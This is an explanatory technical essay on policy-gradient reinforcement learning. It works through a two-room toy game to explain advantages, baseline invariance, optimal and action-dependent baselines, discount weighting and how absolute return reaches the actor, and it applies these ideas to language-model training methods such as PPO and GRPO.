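# Baseline invariance of policy gradients and the reward information an actor receives

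## Actors, critics, returns and advantages

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of its algorithms, directly adjust the program's policy, the rule that gives a probability to each available action, so that actions that turned out well become more likely. Most modern versions compare the outcome with what the policy achieves on average from the same situation and use only the difference to adjust the policy. Picking 10 coins over 8 then produces the same adjustment as picking 3 over 1. If a policy learns only from how actions compare, what can it learn about reward? The terms needed to answer this are easiest to learn from a game small enough to work out by hand.

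### A game with two rooms

An agent stands in a corridor with two doors, each with a toll of 1. The left door leads to a gold room, where the left chest holds 10 coins and the right chest holds 8. The right door leads to a copper room, where the left chest holds 1 coin and the right chest holds 3. The agent opens one chest and the game ends.

The corridor and the two rooms are the *states*. A state includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Going left or right is an *action*. Each action brings a number, the *reward*, which is −1 for a door and the number of coins for a chest. One run from the corridor to an open chest is an *episode*. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) describes the general setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each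 next state and reward given the current state and action, a discount rate, and a distribution over starting states.

The *return* from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

An agent that takes the left door and then the left chest earns a return of −1 + 10 = 9 if γ is 1, and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if γ is 0.9. All the numbers below use γ = 1. The return from any point counts only the rewards received after it, so the return from the gold room excludes the toll and is 10.

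The expected return depends on how the agent behaves, so the remaining definitions are all relative to a *policy* π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For now, we assume the agent chooses its action by a fair coin toss in every state.

- The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy makes every choice from there on. This is also what "absolute return" means here.
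- The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.
- The *advantage* A(s,a) is the difference, Q(s,a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average in that state.

| State | V | Q, left | Q, right | Advantage, left | Advantage, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4.5 | 8 | 1 | +3.5 | −3.5 |
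| Gold room | 9 | 10 | 8 | +1 | −1 |
| Copper room | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | +1 |

The gold room has a value of 9 and the copper room a value of 2, but in each room one chest has an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The better chest is on opposite sides in the two rooms. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the average advantage under the policy is always zero.

The advantages also change when the policy changes. If the agent comes to open the left chest in the gold room three times out of four, V rises to 9.5 and the advantages become +0.5 and −1.5, though the rewards in the chests are the same. The *action gap*, the difference in Q between two actions in the same state, stays at 2.

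### The policy and its score

In practice the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. For a finite list of actions, the network outputs one number per action, its *logit* z(s,a), and a *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z(s,a)) / Σ exp(z(s,b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

Equal logits in the gold room give each chest a probability of ½, and raising the left chest's logit about 1.1 above the right's gives the left chest a probability of ¾. Adding 1000 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. A logit is therefore not an estimate of reward, even though better actions have higher logits in a well-trained policy. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the network usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, as Lehmann describes.

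The *score* of an action is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the parameters, ∇log π(a|s). It points in the direction in parameter space that increases the action's log-probability fastest. For a softmax policy, the score with respect to the logits is 1 − π(a|s) for the action taken and −π(b|s) for every other action b. Under the coin-tossing policy, opening the left chest gives a score of +½ on the left logit and −½ on the right. Under the policy that goes left three times in four, opening the left chest gives only +¼ on the left logit and −¼ on the right, while opening the right chest gives +¾ on the right logit and −¾ on the left. Rarer actions get larger scores, which offsets their appearing less often in the data.

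Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called the same quantity the "characteristic eligibility" of a weight. For a single on–off unit with a logistic output, he derived it as (y − p)x, where y is the unit's output, p is the probability that the unit is on, and x is the input on that weight.

### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

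Training aims to maximise J(θ), the expected return from the start of an episode. Raising it by gradient ascent looks awkward at first, because a change in θ alters which states the agent visits as well as what it does in them, and the agent usually has no formula for the environment. The *policy gradient theorem* removes the difficulty. In words, the gradient of expected return is proportional to the average, over the states the policy visits and the actions it picks there, of the action value times the score:

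∇J(θ) ∝ E[ Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

The constant of proportionality is the average length of an episode, and the learning rate absorbs it. The expression contains no derivative of the state distribution.

Lambert (2026) shows why in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with a derivation for whole episodes. The probability of an episode is the product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The starting-state and transition terms don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, and the gradient of the sum is just the sum of the scores.

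We can check the theorem by hand in the gold room. If p is the probability of choosing the left chest, the room's value is 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p. The derivative of p with respect to the left logit is p(1 − p), which is ¼ when p = ½, so the derivative of the value is 2 × ¼ = ½. The theorem's average for the same logit is also ½ × 10 × ½ + ½ × 8 × (−½) = 2.5 − 2 = ½.

The agent isn't given Q, so REINFORCE, the algorithm Williams introduced, replaces it with the return that actually followed. The present-day form of the algorithm has three steps.

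1. Run the current policy for an episode and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each step t, add up the (discounted) rewards from t to the end to get the return Gₜ.
3. For each step, change the parameters by the learning rate times Gₜ times the score of the action taken.

Suppose the agent takes the left door and the right chest. The rewards are −1 and 8, so the returns are 7 for the door and 8 for the chest, and the update makes both choices more likely, even though the right chest is the worse one. This error averages out over many episodes. Opening the left chest raises that chest's logit by 5 times the learning rate, and opening the right chest lowers it by 4 times the learning rate, so the average change is the correct ½ times the learning rate. But learning is slow because this average is much smaller than the individual updates.

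The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the reward. This step is part of the name REINFORCE, which stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline. A baseline may depend on the state but not on the sampled action, and subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With V = 9 as the baseline in the gold room, the weights 10 and 8 become +1 and −1, and choosing either chest now raises the left logit by ½.

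### What trains the actor and what trains the critic

An algorithm that subtracts V(s) needs an estimate of it. In most deep reinforcement learning, a second learned function, the value network, provides this estimate. The policy network is then called the *actor* and the value network the *critic*, and methods that train both are called actor–critic methods.

The actor's update is the score times an estimated advantage, Â. In code this is usually written as a loss, −Â log π(a|s), with Â held constant during differentiation. The critic's loss is the squared error (G − V̂(s))², where G is the return that followed state s and V̂(s) is the critic's prediction. The mean return minimises the average squared error, so if half the returns from the gold room are 10 and half are 8, the critic's prediction there will settle on 9. In the copper room it will settle on 2. The actor receives only advantages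 of +1 and −1 in both rooms.

Many algorithms don't use the full return. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which Lehmann treats as the archetype of the class, adds up the rewards of a few steps and uses the critic's prediction for the state reached in place of the remaining rewards. It then subtracts the prediction for the starting state to get the advantage. With one step and an accurate critic, the left door's advantage is −1 + 9 − 4.5 = 3.5, as in the table. The critic therefore provides both the baseline and part of the estimate of what the action led to. An error in the baseline adds noise to the actor's update, while an error in the prediction for the state reached can bias it.

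The actor and the critic may be separate networks, or they may share all but their output layers. In a shared network, the optimiser typically minimises the actor's loss plus a multiple of the critic's, so the critic's squared error trains the shared layers to represent whatever predicts absolute return. In a separate actor, only advantage-weighted scores change the weights. Interpreting a feature that predicts return inside a "policy network" therefore requires knowing which design the network uses, especially since separately trained actors and critics end up with different features.

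In practice, an actor's loss often includes extra terms. A3C's loss usually has a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, to keep the policy from settling too early on one action. This bonus depends only on the policy and adds no information about reward.

### The same terms for language models

Developers of large language models use policy gradients after the initial training on text. The reward may come from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. In Lambert's description, the prompt is the starting state, the response is the policy's action, and the reward is one number for the whole response, normally with no discounting.

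The response can be treated as a single large action, which makes the episode one step long, or each token (a word or piece of a word) can be treated as an action. In the second case, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the logits range over the whole vocabulary. With a single reward at the end and γ = 1, both descriptions give the same policy gradient, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and so its score is the sum of their scores. Williams covered this case in 1992 with an episodic version of REINFORCE, which has one reward at the end of k time steps and multiplies the reward minus its baseline by the sum of the k eligibilities.

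Early work on language models relied on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor–critic algorithm that uses an additional copy of the language model as its critic and trains it to predict a value at every token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced later, drops the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, called the *group-mean baseline*. Lambert gives two reasons for dropping the critic: the extra copy takes up memory, and researchers have not settled how best to train a value function on top of a language model.

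Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct responses get a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25. On an easier problem with six successes, the weights are +0.25 and −0.75. Every token in a response gets the same weight, whether it belongs to a decisive line of reasoning or to the filler around it, whereas a good token-level critic could distinguish the two. The original form of GRPO also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a rescaling that is separate from subtracting a baseline.

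### On-policy and off-policy

The expectation in the policy gradient theorem is over actions sampled from the current policy. Lehmann distinguishes the *behaviour policy*, which generates the data, from the *target policy*, which is being improved. Training is *on-policy* when the two are identical and *off-policy* when they differ. REINFORCE is on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the action values of the best policy from data that another policy may have produced.

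An algorithm can correct for a mismatch by *importance sampling*, which multiplies each sample by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's. If the data come from an agent that opened the left chest three times in four, and the target policy chooses each chest with equal probability, each left-chest sample gets a weight of ⅔ and each right-chest sample a weight of 2. This corrects how often each action occurs within a state, but not how often each state occurs, which still depends on the behaviour policy. Lehmann therefore writes the resulting off-policy gradient as an approximation.

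Lambert describes the policy-gradient algorithms for language models as on-policy in derivation but mostly slightly off-policy in practice. Training commonly takes one to four gradient steps on a batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that generated them. In large asynchronous systems, the machines that generate text may also run on older weights than the machines that train. PPO and GRPO include the probability ratio for this reason. They also clip it to a narrow band around 1, so that a sample stops contributing once the policy has moved far enough in the direction set by the sample's advantage.

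## Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Subtracting a baseline changes each individual update but not their average. The proof is short, and it can treat one state at a time.

### The proof and its premises

Fix a state s, and let every sum run over the actions available there.

1. The policy's probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are: Σ π(a|s) = 1.
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives Σ ∇π(a|s) = 0. A change of parameters can only move probability from some actions to others.
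3. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(a|s) = ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s), so ∇π(a|s) = π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s).
4. Putting this into line 2 gives Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = 0. The left side is the average score over the policy's own actions, so the expected score is zero.
5. The baseline b(s) is the same number for every action and comes outside the sum: E[b(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = b(s) × 0 = 0.

Therefore E[(Q(s,a) − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)] = E[Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)] in every state, and so also on average over the states the policy visits. We can check line 4 in the gold room, where under the policy that goes left with probability ¾, the left logit's score averages ¾ × ¼ − ¼ × ¾ = 0.

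This derivation does not use the reward, so the baseline can be a good estimate of V(s), a bad one, or an unrelated number. A half-trained critic can therefore serve as a baseline without biasing the update.

Line 5 of the proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action. The baseline may be random, as long as it is independent of the action given the state, which is how Williams stated the condition in 1992. Line 4 requires the actions to come from the policy being differentiated, because the weights in the sum are that policy's probabilities. If a different policy picks the actions, the scores generally don't cancel unless exact importance weights correct for the mismatch.

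Line 2 exchanges a derivative and a sum, which is always valid for a finite list of actions. For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, and the exchange can fail if the range of possible actions depends on the parameters. For example, if an action is drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, its density is 1/θ, so the score is −1/θ for every action and averages to −1/θ instead of zero. The exchange is valid for the normal distributions common in robot control. Williams derived their scores as (a − μ)/σ² for the mean μ and ((a − μ)² − σ²)/σ³ for the standard deviation σ, and both average to zero by the definitions of μ and σ.

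Williams proved that the average update is the learning rate times the true gradient for any baseline that meets his condition. His theorems covered tasks with an immediate reward and episodes with a single reward at the end. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour published the policy gradient theorem for longer tasks with rewards along the way. By the same argument, any function of the state can be added to the action values in these tasks without changing the gradient.

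### The gradient as a covariance

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average score is zero, the second part vanishes, and what remains is the policy gradient at that state:

E[Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)] = Cov(Q(s,a), ∇log π(a|s))

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) develops this form for language models. For a given prompt, the gradient is the covariance between a response's reward and its score. It can also be written token by token, as a sum of covariances between Q and the score, one for each partial response. A covariance measures how two quantities vary together, so adding a constant to either has no effect. The gradient therefore does not depend on the general level of Q.

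For a softmax policy, the covariance simplifies, and the derivative with respect to the logit of action a is π(a|s) A(s,a), the action's probability times its advantage. With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, the derivative with respect to the first logit is p(1 − p) times the action gap.

In an example state, the policy picks the first action with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.75, and the actions have values 1 and 3. The value of the state is 2.5, so the advantages are −1.5 and +0.5. The gradient is 0.25 × (−1.5) = −0.375 for the first logit and 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.375 for the second.

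An algorithm that samples one action at a time updates with that sample's gradient rather than the expected gradient. The score for the first logit is +0.75 when it samples the first action and −0.25 when it samples the second. The table gives the resulting updates to the first logit, leaving out the learning rate.

| Action values | Baseline | Update after first action | Update after second action | Average | Standard deviation |
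|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | none | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.375 | 0.65 |
| 101 and 103 | none | 75.75 | −25.75 | −0.375 | 43.95 |
| 101 and 103 | V = 102.5 | −1.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0.43 |

Adding 100 to both values does not change the average update but makes the noise nearly 70 times larger. Without a baseline, the algorithm would then need to average about 13,700 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. It needed three samples before the 100 was added, and it needs two with V as the baseline. Subtracting V also gives both updates the right sign, whereas the raw update after the first action strongly favours the worse choice.

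The level of reward therefore affects individual updates but not their average. The theorem applies only to the average update from fixed parameters, so two runs with different baselines may follow different paths.

### Which baselines qualify

The baseline can be a constant or a running average of past rewards. Williams discussed an exponentially weighted average, which is valid as long as it includes the current action and reward only after the policy update.

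The baseline at a given step can depend on the current state and on any earlier states, actions and rewards, as Keane and Gao (2022) allow in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*. The earlier actions are already fixed when the policy draws the new one, so the new action's score still averages to zero. In the two-room game, the baseline for the chest could therefore depend on which door the agent took.

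When a language model gives several responses to one prompt, the responses are independent of each other given the prompt. The baseline for one response can therefore be the average reward of the others, a *leave-one-out* mean. The group mean also includes the response's own reward, so it is not independent of that response, but using it as the baseline only changes the gradient's scale. Han and Hu show that with G responses, subtracting the group mean gives each response exactly (G − 1)/G times the weight it would get from subtracting the leave-one-out mean.

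In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, the group mean gave weights of +0.75 and −0.25. With leave-one-out means, a correct response is compared with one success in seven and an incorrect one with two in seven, so the weights are about +0.857 and −0.286. The first pair is ⅞ of the second, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. (If all eight rewards are equal, both methods give weights of zero.)

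The group mean includes one eighth of the response's own reward, and subtracting that part reduces the expected gradient by one eighth. The rest of the mean comes from the other seven responses, which are independent, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient.

More baselines are admissible when an action has several parts. For example, a robot policy often draws the force on each joint independently, given the state. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, point out that the score is then a sum with one term per joint, and that the baseline for one joint's term may depend on the forces chosen for all the other joints, though not on that joint's own force. Given the state, the force on the elbow carries no information about the force drawn for the wrist, so the wrist's score still averages to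 zero. The same holds for several agents that act independently given the state.

### Baselines that depend on the sampled action

If the baseline depends on the action whose score it multiplies, line 5 of the proof fails because b(s,a) has to stay inside the sum. Subtracting the baseline then removes Σ b(s,a) ∇π(a|s) from the expected update, which is generally not zero.

In the corridor of the two-room game, a baseline that depends on the action can reduce the expected gradient to zero. Under the coin-tossing policy, the doors have action values of 8 and 1, so the gradient for the left door's logit is ¼ × 7 = 1.75. Suppose a programmer mistakenly subtracts the value of the room the agent enters instead of the value of the corridor. The left door gets a weight of 8 − 9 = −1 and the right door 1 − 2 = −1. With equal weights the expected update is zero, so the agent does not learn to prefer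 the gold room. The room is a state, but the agent reaches it after acting, so the value subtracted depends on the action.

An algorithm can compensate by adding the missing term back. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, write the corrected update, for a baseline φ(s,a), as

(Â − φ(s,a)) ∇log π(a|s) + ∇E[φ(s,a)]

where Â is the estimate of how well the action turned out, and the gradient in the last term acts on the policy's probabilities. If φ equals Q and the returns are deterministic, the first term is always zero and the correction provides the entire gradient, with no noise from sampling the action. Several groups built algorithms on this idea in 2017 and 2018 and reported large reductions in variance and faster learning.

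Tucker and colleagues doubted the explanation. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, which come from randomness in what happens after the action, which action the policy draws, and which states the agent visits. A baseline affects only the second part, so replacing V with an action-dependent baseline can reduce the variance by at most what remains of that part under V.

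What V left behind was small compared with the noise from later events, both on a simple task of steering a point mass and on a simulated humanoid with full discounted returns. With a smoother estimator that relies partly on the critic's predictions, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one gave about the same variance as a learned state-dependent baseline. Both learned baselines were far worse than their perfect versions, so fitting the critic better offered more than giving the baseline access to the action.

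The researchers then read the code behind the earlier results. They found that the code for the Q-Prop algorithm divided the first term of the update by the standard deviation of the batch but didn't scale the correction term to match, which biased the update. When they scaled both terms alike, Q-Prop did no better than trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The biased original beat both TRPO and the corrected Q-Prop on the two simulated robots they tested.

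Scaling the two terms differently can reverse the direction of the expected update. In the 1-versus-3 example, suppose a badly fitted φ swaps the rewards, giving 3 to the first action and 1 to the second. For the first logit, the first term averages −0.75 and the correction is +0.375, which add up to the correct −0.375. Dividing only the first term by 4 changes the total to +0.1875, so the expected update raises the logit of the worse action.

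A second program, which implemented Stein control variates, fitted its baseline to a batch of data and then used it on the same batch. This biases the gradient because the baseline depends on the sampled actions through their returns. A flexible enough network could memorise the batch and reduce every weight in the gradient estimate to zero. The biased version performed best on the humanoid but was unstable on the other robot. The unbiased versions performed alike, whether or not their baselines depended on the action. The paper that introduced the method reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but Tucker and colleagues traced these to a poorly trained value function in the comparison and obtained a similar reduction by adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline.

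So the gains in reward were often real, but they came from accepting bias in return for less variance. The authors still expect action-dependent baselines to help where a single action can decide the outcome, as when an agent walks along a cliff. They did not check the code of Wu and colleagues, which was not public at the time. The factorised baselines that Wu and colleagues use need no correction term.

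### The baseline with the least variance

Williams wrote that his analysis offered no basis for choosing between baselines, although experiments clearly favoured ones that track expected reward. A criterion has to come from the variance. The second moment of the update in a state is E[(Q − b)² ‖score‖²], where ‖score‖² is the squared length of the score vector. The average update doesn't depend on b, so minimising this quantity also minimises the variance. It is a quadratic in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives

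b*(s) = E[Q(s,a) ‖score‖²] / E[‖score‖²]

Han and Hu credit Greensmith and colleagues (2004) with the corresponding formula for a single reward. Like V, b* is an average of the action values, but it also weights each action by its squared score. Rare actions have large scores, so b* lies closer to their values than V does.

In the 1-versus-3 example, the squared length of the score is 1.125 for the first action and 0.125 for the second. The formula gives b* = 0.5625 / 0.375 = 1.5, which is below V = 2.5. Subtracting 1.5 leaves weights of −0.5 and +1.5. The update to the first logit is then −0.5 × 0.75 = −0.375 after the first action and 1.5 × (−0.25) = −0.375 after the second, so either sample gives the exact gradient.

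For any softmax policy with two actions, b* removes the noise from sampling by weighting each action's value by the other action's probability. As the policy comes to favour the better action, V approaches that action's value while b* approaches the value of the worse one. V and b* are equal when both actions are equally likely, which is why subtracting V = 9 in the gold room already made both chests produce the same update.

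The state value V is the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate only if the action values are uncorrelated with the squared norm of the score. Keane and Gao give the special case where every action's score has the same norm, which they expect almost no real policy to satisfy. For language models, Han and Hu note that the squared norm grows with response length, which tends to correlate with reward, so the mean reward may be far from the best baseline.

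Keane and Gao constructed a game of two coin flips in which their optimal baseline removes all the variance, while using V as the baseline leaves variance that grows without limit as the payoffs are scaled up. But the optimal baseline didn't improve learning when they added a learned version of it to PPO on two standard control tasks, a walking robot and a lunar lander, and repeated each experiment 50 times. It made no meaningful difference on the walker, and ordinary PPO learned slightly faster on the lander.

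One problem is that b*, the "optimal" baseline, is harder to learn than V. In tests that froze the policy and trained only the baselines, full returns had lower variance with a learned V than with a learned b*. Using the value function to replace later rewards, as A3C does, reduced variance far more in these tests than any baseline did. V is therefore a sensible default, though the proof does not require it.

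### Is the advantage an artefact?

If any function of the state can serve as the baseline, and V isn't even the best one, the advantage can look like an artefact of one popular choice. On this view, Q is the fundamental quantity in policy gradients, and the advantage appears only because programmers choose to subtract V.

This is correct as advice on building estimators. Following the policy gradient doesn't require estimating an advantage, and lacking a critic is not a flaw in methods that compare each response with others to the same prompt.

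The actor learns from advantages even without a baseline. In the second row of the table, the action values are 101 and 103 and there is no baseline, yet the average update is still 0.25 × (−1.5), the probability times the advantage. Subtracting V makes the advantage visible in each sample, but the average already depended on it. Dividing the expected update for each logit by the action's probability recovers the advantages, but no calculation on the expected update can determine whether the values were 1 and 3 or 101 and 103.

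What is conventional about the advantage is its zero point, which shifts with the policy. Written out, the advantage is a weighted average of action gaps:

A(s,a) = Σ π(b|s) (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

The gaps between action values don't depend on where zero is set. A state with K actions has K action values but only K − 1 independent gaps, and the remaining degree of freedom is the overall level of the values. With a separate logit for every action in every state, the expected update contains all the gaps, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A network that shares weights between states sums the contributions from those states. This can make the individual gaps harder to distinguish, but the level remains absent because the baseline identity removes it within each state.

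### Updates with the wrong discount weighting

The proof treats each state separately, so it holds however an algorithm weights the states. Most implementations use weights that don't match their stated objective, and the proof still applies to them.

If the objective is the discounted return from the start of the episode, the gradient contribution from the state at step t should be multiplied by γᵗ. Most programs discount the rewards inside the return but omit this outer factor. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including A3C and PPO. All eight omit the factor, and only one of the original papers draws attention to this.

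The resulting update need not be the gradient of anything. The proof uses an agent that makes at most two choices. The right first choice leads to a second state, and the right choice there earns a reward of 1; everything else earns nothing. Let σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂) be the probabilities of the two right choices, where σ is the logistic function and σ′ its derivative. Without the outer factor, the expected updates are

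- γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂) for the first parameter, and
- σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂) for the second.

If the two expressions were the gradient of a smooth function, differentiating the first by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating the second by θ₁. The results are γ σ′(θ₁) σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁) σ′(θ₂), which differ whenever γ is below 1. They are equal when γ is 1, as in most training of language models. For smaller γ, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

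Nota and Thomas also give a case in which following the exact expected update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls the choice in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward 2 higher than action 2. In the second, its immediate reward is 4 lower, but it leads to a later reward of 100, which the update leaves out because γ is 0. The agent visits both states in every episode, and the update weights them equally, so the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 2 and the policy moves towards always choosing action 2. Its total return falls towards −99, when +99 was available. The true discounted gradient gives the second state no weight, so following it would have led to action 1. Nota and Thomas add that algorithms without the outer factor have still worked well in practice, and that nobody has fully explained why.

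The baseline identity still holds, because the baseline contributes zero in expectation at each state, whether the state's weight is 1 or γᵗ. For the same reason, no baseline can correct the faulty weighting. In the second state of the last example, action 1 still looks worse by 4, whatever number the algorithm subtracts from both values.

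## How absolute return still reaches the actor through earlier choices

Within each state, the return that all actions share drops out of the expected update. But absolute return still affects the actor's training in most tasks with more than one decision, because an agent's earlier actions help determine which states it reaches.

### The value of the next state

An action value consists of the reward for the action itself and the return from whatever state comes next. The advantage is therefore

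A(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where s′ is the next state and the average runs over the environment's randomness. Subtracting V(s) removes the value of the state in which the agent is choosing. The value of the next state stays in, and that value is an absolute return. In the gap between two actions V(s) cancels, which leaves the difference in expected reward plus γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state.

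The two-room game with different numbers shows how large this second part can be. Suppose the doors are free, the chests in room A hold 100 and 101 coins, and those in room B hold 1 and 2. The left door leads to A and the right door to B. The agent still makes every choice by a fair coin toss, and γ is 1. The value of room A is 100.5, that of room B is 1.5, and that of the corridor is 51.

In both the rich room and the poor room, the advantages of the chests are +0.5 and −0.5, so their expected updates are the same. At the doors, the advantages are 100.5 − 51 = +49.5 and 1.5 − 51 = −49.5. The action gap between the doors is 99, the difference between the values of the two rooms.

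In an episode that goes through the left door to the chest with 101 coins, REINFORCE uses the return of 101 twice. The chest gets a weight of 101 − 100.5 = 0.5 and the door gets a weight of 101 − 51 = 50. Each action has its own baseline, so subtracting the room's value when weighting the chest does not change the door's weight. Most of the actor's training signal in this game comes from a difference in absolute return. The expected update to the left door's logit is ¼ × 99 = 24.75 times the learning rate, while the better chest's logit gets only ¼ times the learning rate on each visit to a room.

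The 99-coin difference still affects how the actor learns to choose between the doors. If a programmer took 99 coins out of each chest in room A and paid them at the left door instead, the two rooms would be equally rich, but every advantage would stay the same. This is a case of potential shaping. The actor learns that the left door leads to 99 more coins than the right one, but its expected updates don't depend on whether those coins arrive at the door or in the chests.

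### Chosen rooms and assigned rooms

If there are no doors and the environment places the agent in a room by coin toss, the average return is still 51, and room A still returns 99 more than room B on average. But the agent takes no action before it arrives, so the 99 does not multiply any score. The only updates are for the choice of chest, with advantages of ±0.5. Filling room A's chests with 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 coins would not change any expected update.

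Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give a formula that covers both versions of the game. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, and split the return of an episode into

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ (A(sₜ,aₜ) + γB(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁))

V(s₀) is the value of the starting state. The advantages A are the effect of the agent's actions, which Pan and Schölkopf call skill. The terms B are luck. Each one is the value of the state that came next, minus the average value of the states that could have followed that action. In their example of a fair lottery, every choice of numbers has the same expected reward, so a win is entirely luck.

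The table splits the best chest's return of 101 in this way. In the middle row, the agent picks a door, but each door leads to the wrong room 40% of the time.

| What determines the room | Value at the start | Advantage of the door | Luck | Advantage of the chest | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice of door | 51 | 49.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 101 |
| The choice of door, 60% reliable | 51 | 9.9 | 39.6 | 0.5 | 101 |
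| A coin toss by the environment | 51 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 101 |

As the agent loses control over which room it reaches, more of the same difference in coins counts as luck and less as the door's advantage. Luck averages to zero after any given action, so it can make individual updates noisier but doesn't change the expected update. With the unreliable doors, the gap between left and right is (0.6 − 0.4) × 99 = 19.8. In general, a later state's value in the gap between two actions is weighted by the difference in their probabilities of leading to that state, so it cancels if both lead there equally often.

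Absolute return also has an indirect effect, because the policy gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, and the agent's choice of door determines how often it visits each room. Once the actor takes the left door 99 times in 100, the expected update for the better chest in room B falls to 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025 per episode. Room B's low return has slowed the learning of which chest is better there, although the chests' advantages haven't changed. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives a two-state example in which this effect is severe. The policy at first spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first, its share of time in the second drops as low as one in ten million, and the average reward stays on a long plateau because the agent learns almost nothing in the second state.

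### A constant added to every reward

The choice between the two doors depends only on the difference between the rooms' returns, so adding 1000 coins to all four chests leaves the advantages at the doors at ±49.5. Absolute return matters when one option has a fixed return, such as leaving the game, which returns zero because nothing follows it. If a third door leads out of the game, the action gap between room B's door and the exit equals room B's entire absolute return, which is 1.5, or 1001.5 with the extra coins.

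Subtracting a baseline from the return is different from adding a constant to every reward. Suppose an agent can either stop, which ends the episode immediately with a return of 0, or go on for ten steps with a reward of c at each step, for a return of 10c. The agent should go on if c = +1 and stop if c = −1.

With c = −1, stopping is better by 10, whatever baseline the algorithm subtracts from both returns. But adding 2 to every reward changes c to +1. This adds 20 to the return from going on and nothing to the return from stopping, because stopping skips the ten steps where the agent would have collected the extra reward.

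If the episode length is fixed, an agent that stops has to wait out the ten steps with a reward of 0 at each. Adding 2 to every reward then raises the return from going on from −10 to +10 and the return from stopping from 0 to 20, so stopping is still better by 10. In an undiscounted task, adding k to every reward raises each action value by k times the expected number of remaining steps. The constant cancels like a baseline if that number is the same for every action in the state. If actions can change the episode length, the constant favors longer episodes when k is positive and shorter ones when k is negative.

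Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied rewards learned from people's choices between two stretches of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes the sums for two equally long stretches by the same amount, so the choices contain no information about the constant, and the learned reward may be off by any amount. In a maze that ends at the goal, a reward of −1 per step teaches an agent to reach the goal quickly, but with +1 per step, every optimal policy avoids it. Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on learned rewards in such mazes did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for the missing constant.

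The effect of a constant in a network's outputs depends on how the outputs are used. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a network that learns advantages from preferences, where the data again leave a constant undetermined. The constant does not affect the choices of an agent that picks the action with the highest output. But if a programmer uses the outputs as rewards, the constant can determine whether the agent seeks or avoids the end of the episode.

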